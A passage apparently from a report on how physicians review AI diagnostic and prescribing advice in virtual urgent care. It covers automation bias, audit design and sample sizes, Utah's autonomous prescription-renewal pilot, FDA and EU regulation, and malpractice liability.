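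That seems a reasonable trade-off, and the true yield may be higher because the count includes only disputed visits with a serious shortcoming. The count also depends on what patients happened to reveal, and nobody knows how many changes physicians missed because they did not ask.

Of the 25 questions, the physician should repeat only those whose answers could change the plan, because repeating them all would waste the patient's effort. For a suspected bladder infection, these include questions about fever, back pain, vomiting, pregnancy, drug allergies, and recent antibiotics or cultures. An open prompt such as "Tell me what's been happening" lets the patient correct the record, while "No fever, right?" invites her to agree with it.

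If a patient's answer has changed, the AI recommendation is out of date, and the clinic can either mark it as outdated or run the AI again with the corrected answer. The physician should enter only the new fact, not a suspected diagnosis, or the AI may echo the physician as it did in Everett and colleagues' trial. For eye and mouth complaints, a photograph taken before the call could give the AI some of what the physician sees.

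A warning sign is a physician whose notes repeat the chat summary word for word and never record a correction.

### Whether a physician has to decide at all

These steps take physicians' time, and some researchers doubt that the time is well spent. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, while clinicians with AI help scored 57.5%. Medical Economics describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists who reviewed 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. In a 2026 JAMA article summarized by epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care on five basic cognitive tasks than physicians or physician-controlled teams.

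If that is right, the worst arrangement is to have physicians sign off on AI recommendations in a hurry. When a physician approves every recommendation, patients get the same decisions the AI would have made alone, but later and at greater expense, and anyone who sees the signature may assume that the physician checked them.

A common argument for physician review is that physicians catch problems the AI can't detect. Tests on written cases don't measure this ability, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. In a real visit, the patient may mention a fever only when the physician asks. Physicians also don't have to be more accurate than the AI overall to improve on its decisions. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, if physicians had overridden the AI only when their own plan was better, the share of optimal decisions would have been about 9 percentage points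 higher than the AI's. But their actual decisions scored below the AI's, so review doesn't guarantee this benefit.

The argument for involving a physician is stronger when the physician talks to the patient than when they only read what the AI has written.

#### Approving a plan the AI has written

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers had a version of AMIE take histories by text chat from actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE was not allowed to give the actors individual medical advice. It wrote a summary with possible diagnoses and a management plan, which a primary care physician later reviewed and could change. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians took histories under the same restriction, and physicians reviewed their work in the same way.

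AMIE took better histories than either group and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The decisions after the physician's review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing AMIE's work than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations. This arrangement could let one physician handle many more patients, and patients receive no advice until the physician approves it.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the human clinicians, who do not normally take a history without giving advice. Better final decisions also don't show that the review caught errors, because they could reflect better drafts. To find out, researchers would need to count the mistakes that reviewers corrected, missed and introduced. The simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients gives reason for concern, because physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty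 drafts. In real use, a physician reviewing a chat later also could not see the patient and would have to contact her again to ask about a symptom missing from the chat.

Reviewing a plan after the patient has received it is an even weaker safeguard. It can reveal a pattern of errors in time to protect later patients, but the first patient may already have taken the wrong drug.

#### AI acting alone in Utah

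Utah is testing prescription renewals by an AI without a physician. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, the company that reported 99.2% agreement on treatment plans. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about the medicine and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to one of the company's physicians.

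According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the program has three phases. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the third phase, the AI works alone and refers patients to a clinician only when its rules require it. Pharmacists can also refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

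According to Doctronic's data for January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. The company reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. The law firm Hooper Lundy wrote in a note that the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk."

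These results are encouraging but weak. The 97% is a concordance rate, and most renewals are probably appropriate. If physicians would approve 97% of requests anyway, software that renewed everything would also reach 97%. Even if someone had followed up all 600 patients, seeing no adverse events would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200 (3 / 600, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). Because the AI completed only about a quarter of the requests, it may have saved physicians less work than the total suggests.

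The case for autonomy is better for refills than for urgent care, because another prescriber has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and missing a refill can also be harmful. Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of the 190 medicines low risk but warns that such programs tend to grow (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Utah's program has already grown to include further pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

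The main objection is that the AI may lack information it needs. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests, and public documents do not show that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and compares the benefits with the information prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug. The state's medical licensing board objected to the lack of clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*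 adds that patients who skip a visit lose a chance for preventive care.

Even excellent results from Utah would not justify leaving our patient's treatment to an AI, because her bladder infection would need a new diagnosis and a new drug. Harm among the patients an autonomous system did not refer to anyone is the sign that it is failing, and the clinic can find this harm only by contacting a sample of those patients.

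### One design for a urinary infection visit

This proposed design keeps a physician in the visit and puts most of the effort where the physician can learn something new. It is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested the whole combination.

1. Before the call, the AI interviews the patient and the clinic stores its recommendation. If her estimated chance of needing an emergency department is in the middle range, the physician sees only the prompt to consider sending her there.
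2. The physician reads the patient's answers and her record, with a list of important questions that the chat did not ask. The recommendation stays hidden.
3. On the call, the physician asks an open question and then checks for fever, back pain, vomiting, pregnancy, allergies, and recent antibiotics or cultures.
4. The physician enters a provisional diagnosis, tests, drug and place of care with a few clicks.
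5. The recommendation appears, with one leading diagnosis and the facts behind it. If the patient has changed an important answer, the clinic's software runs the AI again or marks the recommendation as outdated.
6. The software highlights any differences from the provisional decision. The physician can decline a suggested test with one click and a short reason, such as "culture taken elsewhere."
7. Before the order goes out, fixed rules check the drug against her allergies and the plan against the danger signs. Only these checks can stop the order.
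8. The culture result goes back to the physician who treated her, along with the provisional decision and the AI recommendation.

Different steps catch different mistakes.

| What goes wrong | What should catch it |
| --- | --- |
| The physician plans an antibiotic without a culture | The highlighted difference in step 6 |
| The AI suggests a sulfa drug and the physician accepts it | The allergy check in step 7 |
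| The chat never asked about fever, and the AI recommendation is for a simple bladder infection | The list in step 2 and the question in step 3 |
| The physician and the AI choose the same antibiotic, but the bacteria are resistant to it | The culture result in step 8 |

The extra work might take a minute or two of a visit that now averages 17.7 minutes. If that proves too long, the clinic could ask for a provisional decision in only a random quarter of visits, which would still let it compare decisions before and after the advice. It should keep the step 3 questions in every visit, because if nobody asks about a fever, neither the AI recommendation nor the physician's decision will account for it, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

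## Auditing the review after launch and meeting legal requirements

Physicians who check the AI's advice carefully in the first month may have stopped by the sixth. Their rate of agreement with the AI rises both when they learn from good advice and when they start copying it, so to tell which is happening, the clinic also has to measure whether their decisions are getting better.

### Five measures and their warning signs

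| What the clinic measures | What a bad reading looks like |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the physician opened the advice, and when | Physicians rarely open it, or open it only after sending the orders |
| The physician's provisional decision, in a random quarter of visits | Provisional decisions get worse over the months, so physicians may be losing skill or no longer trying |
| Agreement with the advice when it is visible and when it is hidden at random | Seeing the advice raises agreement with wrong advice about as much as with right advice |
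| Blinded adjudicators' grades for a sample of all visits, including agreements | Agreement rises, but the share of acceptable final decisions does not |
| Return visits, emergency care and antibiotic use over the next two weeks | More patients whom the clinic kept at home need emergency care, or more patients with viral infections get antibiotics |

Grading only the disagreements would take less work, but it can make a clinic appear to improve while its care gets worse. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice in 140 of 1,000 visits. If physicians follow 40% of that advice, they repeat the AI's mistake in 56 visits and reject it in 84. If they later follow 80%, they repeat the mistake in 112 visits and reject it in 28. An audit of disagreements would then miss all 112 shared mistakes and find only a third as many wrong recommendations as before, so the AI would appear to have improved.

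The clinic should call or message a random sample of patients, because its own records may not show what happened to them. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. They linked the chatbot's logs to hospital records and found that 17% of the patients with access used it. Access reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Return visits within two weeks fell by 1.2 points, but the evidence was borderline, and the researchers caution that patients may have changed how they sought care without being any healthier. Return visits are also an unreliable measure of health for a virtual clinic, since a patient whose kidney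 infection gets worse may go to the nearest emergency department and never contact the clinic again.

### Hiding the advice in real visits

An ethics board would have to approve hiding the advice. The clinic could hide it only in low-risk visits and keep the allergy and danger-sign checks running for everyone, but the results would then apply only to low-risk visits, where mistakes matter least. No trial has shown that seeing the advice improves patients' health in virtual urgent care, which favors approval. However, the Cedars-Sinai adjudicators rated the advice better than the physicians' decisions overall, so some patients may miss out on a useful test if it is hidden. A rule for stopping early if patients do worse without the advice would partly address that objection.

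A clinic could also adapt the design of Chen and colleagues' experiment to detect whether physicians carry habits from visits with advice into visits without it. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to an exposed or an unexposed group, then gave chatbot access to half of the exposed physicians' patients. A clinic could similarly hide the advice from some physicians in every visit and from the rest in half of their visits. If the second group's decisions without advice resemble the AI's more closely than the first group's do, the advice has probably influenced visits where it was hidden. Chen and colleagues found no such effect, but only about one in twelve of the exposed physicians' patients would have used the chatbot. Physicians who see advice on their own screens in half of their visits would have far more opportunity to learn from it.

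In that experiment, the AI changed decisions even though it advised only the patients. The AI at Cedars-Sinai Connect could also influence decisions through the patient when the physician's screen hides the advice, so the comparison would measure only the added effect of showing the advice to the physician.

### How many visits the comparison needs

In the Madrid simulation, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in about 40% of cases when it was hidden and 57% when it was visible. With only 98 wrong-advice cases, the simulation had about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference that large. For an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong-advice cases in each arm is:

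n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.43] / (0.57 − 0.40)² ≈ 132

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The clinic can't choose which visits will involve wrong advice, so it has to divide 132 by the AI's error rate.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Visits per arm | Visits in both arms | Time at Cedars-Sinai Connect's 2024 pace | Adjudicators' time |
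| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | about 940 | about 1,900 | 4½ months | about 1,260 hours |
| 2% | about 6,600 | about 13,200 | 2½ years | about 8,800 hours |

The last column assumes two adjudicators who each spend 20 minutes on every visit, as in the Cedars-Sinai study. They have to grade every visit because nobody knows in advance where the AI was wrong. For most clinics, the grading time would be a bigger obstacle than the number of patients.

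The comparison needs more visits if the clinic hides the advice less often. At a 14% error rate, the total rises from about 1,900 visits to 2,500 if the clinic hides the advice in a quarter of them, and to 5,200 if it hides it in a tenth. Assigning each physician to a single arm also raises the total, because one physician's decisions tend to resemble one another. This multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per physician and ρ is the correlation between one physician's decisions. With 15 such cases per physician and a correlation of 0.05, the clinic would need 1.7 times as many visits.

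### Why a better AI is harder to audit

As errors become rarer, physicians get less practice spotting them and have less reason to look. In 100 visits, a physician would encounter about two wrong recommendations at a 2% error rate and 14 at a 14% rate. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtler, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

Adjudicators' mistakes also matter more when the AI's errors are rare. For example, adjudicators might catch every wrong recommendation but also mark 5% of the right ones as wrong.

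| In 1,000 visits | AI wrong in 14% | AI wrong in 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations, all caught | 140 | 20 |
| Right recommendations marked as wrong | 43 | 49 |
| Share of the "wrong" advice that was right | 23% | 71% |

With the better AI, physicians could be following good advice in most of the cases the audit counts as over-reliance. The Cedars-Sinai adjudicators' first grades often differed widely, so a 5% grading error rate is probably optimistic. A second review of every recommendation marked as wrong would help, as would test results, such as a culture that shows which antibiotic would have worked.

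A study lasting two and a half years would probably also outlast the version of the AI being measured. The clinic would do better to record the software version for every visit and repeat a smaller set of checks after each update.

### What planted errors can replace

The quickest way to get enough examples of wrong advice is to plant them in practice cases. In a clinic with 18 physicians, each would need only seven or eight cases with wrong advice and about as many with none. Within a week, the clinic could find out whether its physicians catch the error when the AI recommends a sulfa drug for an allergic patient, or whether a new screen layout helps them catch it.

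Practice cases can't show how often physicians follow wrong advice in routine care, because physicians who know they are being tested may check more carefully. Practice cases also have to contain errors more often than real cases do, since at a true error rate of 2%, a physician would have to work through 350 cases to encounter seven errors.

Actors who book visits as patients would make the test more realistic. Chen and colleagues cite research that used simulated patients to study antibiotic prescribing. If physicians agreed in advance that a few patients each month would be actors, the clinic could safely alter the advice for those visits and cancel the orders afterwards. Actors would take up appointments, so they could supply only a few cases. Practice cases and actors can replace much of the testing of a new display, but the clinic still needs real visits to learn the AI's error rate,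 how often physicians follow the errors that actually occur, and what happens to patients.

### What US law requires of the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Unlike the Act, the guidance is not binding.

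To qualify for the exemption, software must:

1. not analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG
2. display or analyze medical information
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional
4. enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that they don't rely primarily on the software

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, the data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The output should also give the facts about the individual patient and show which are missing. A line such as "Fever: not asked" on our patient's screen would show a missing fact.

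The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Its definition of automation bias includes errors of omission as well as commission. It reasons that urgency increases this bias because users have too little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. Earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion, according to the National Law Review.

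One of the FDA's examples resembles our patient's visit. In it, software uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements.

Other features of a virtual clinic could fall outside the exemption. The FDA treats alarms for life-threatening conditions, such as sepsis, as devices, and an AI prompt about emergency care might resemble such an alarm. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device, although other FDA policies may spare low-risk products from enforcement. An AI that analyzed patients' photographs would fail the exemption's first criterion.

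None of this shows that physicians review the advice. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a well-explained recommendation could meet that criterion even if no physician scrolled down to read it. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no minimum for how many errors users must catch.

The FDA is considering closer monitoring of generative AI, such as chatbots. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a regulatory consultancy, describes three options from the agency's August 2026 paper: repeating the tests used before launch, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for changes in performance over time. The FDA also asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before launch. All three options examine the AI's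 output, so a product could do well on them even if physicians approved its remaining mistakes. The FDA's paper does not set policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may take months or years.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has similar expectations. Its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI recommends testing models on local patients and workflows before launch and monitoring them continuously afterwards (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

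### Duties to review in Europe and US states

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (which the Act calls automation bias), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

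These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes emergency patient triage. Annex I includes the law on medical devices, so the later date would apply to most diagnostic software. Even then, a clinic could train physicians on automation bias and give them an override button without learning whether they ever catch an error.

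Some US states have their own rules. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 (2025) allows practitioners to use AI to recommend diagnoses and treatments if they review the records created with it, and requires them to tell patients they use AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030 (2024) requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Another California law, Assembly Bill 489, prohibits AI developers and operators from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care, as Chen and colleagues note.

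The exemption in Assembly Bill 3030 requires review but not evidence that the review works. A clinic could send patients faulty drafts like those most physicians overlooked in the simulation, and it would not need to include a disclaimer because a physician had read them.

### Whether liability pushes physicians to defer

A physician can face a malpractice claim for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. With so few real cases, researchers have mostly asked members of the public to act as jurors.

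Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI found it. The same mistake was much riskier legally when the radiologist disagreed with the AI than when both missed the bleed. When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share blaming the radiologist for a bleed both had missed fell to a third.

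*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. Participants judged a physician whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The ratings below, from 1,202 US adults, show how much they agreed that other careful physicians could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 (strongly agree).

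| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's recommendation of a dose raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A physician who rejects standard advice loses both advantages. When the AI recommends something nonstandard, the physician can have only one of them, and participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. German physicians also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it.

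Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage physicians from using AI. Their results also show that physicians have an incentive to defer to AI, at least when its advice is standard, which matters to a clinic worried about over-reliance. This incentive is helpful when the AI recommends a urine culture for our patient, but harmful when the standard advice is wrong for her, such as prescribing a common sulfa drug despite her allergy.

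Recording a decision before seeing the advice might reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% did when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, even though the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

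These experiments measure jurors' opinions, and nobody has shown how much those opinions change what physicians do. Physicians' own fears may have the opposite effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried about colleagues relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which physicians underuse the AI when liability is moderate but overuse it when liability is high, because high liability also leads the developer to make the AI more accurate.

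Fear of liability could also distort the clinic's monitoring. One of the ten physicians worried that recording whether they accepted or rejected the advice could affect their liability. Physicians who share that worry might avoid opening the advice or choose the safest-sounding reason for overriding it. The clinic should tell physicians who can see the logs and whether a court could obtain them. A short, specific reason such as "culture taken elsewhere" is useful to the adjudicator and gives the physician a better defense than "clinical judgment."

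Physicians may not bear all the risk in future. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require physicians to use a particular AI product. Under such a rule, a virtual clinic with a built-in AI could be liable for the AI's mistakes even if a physician had approved every decision.
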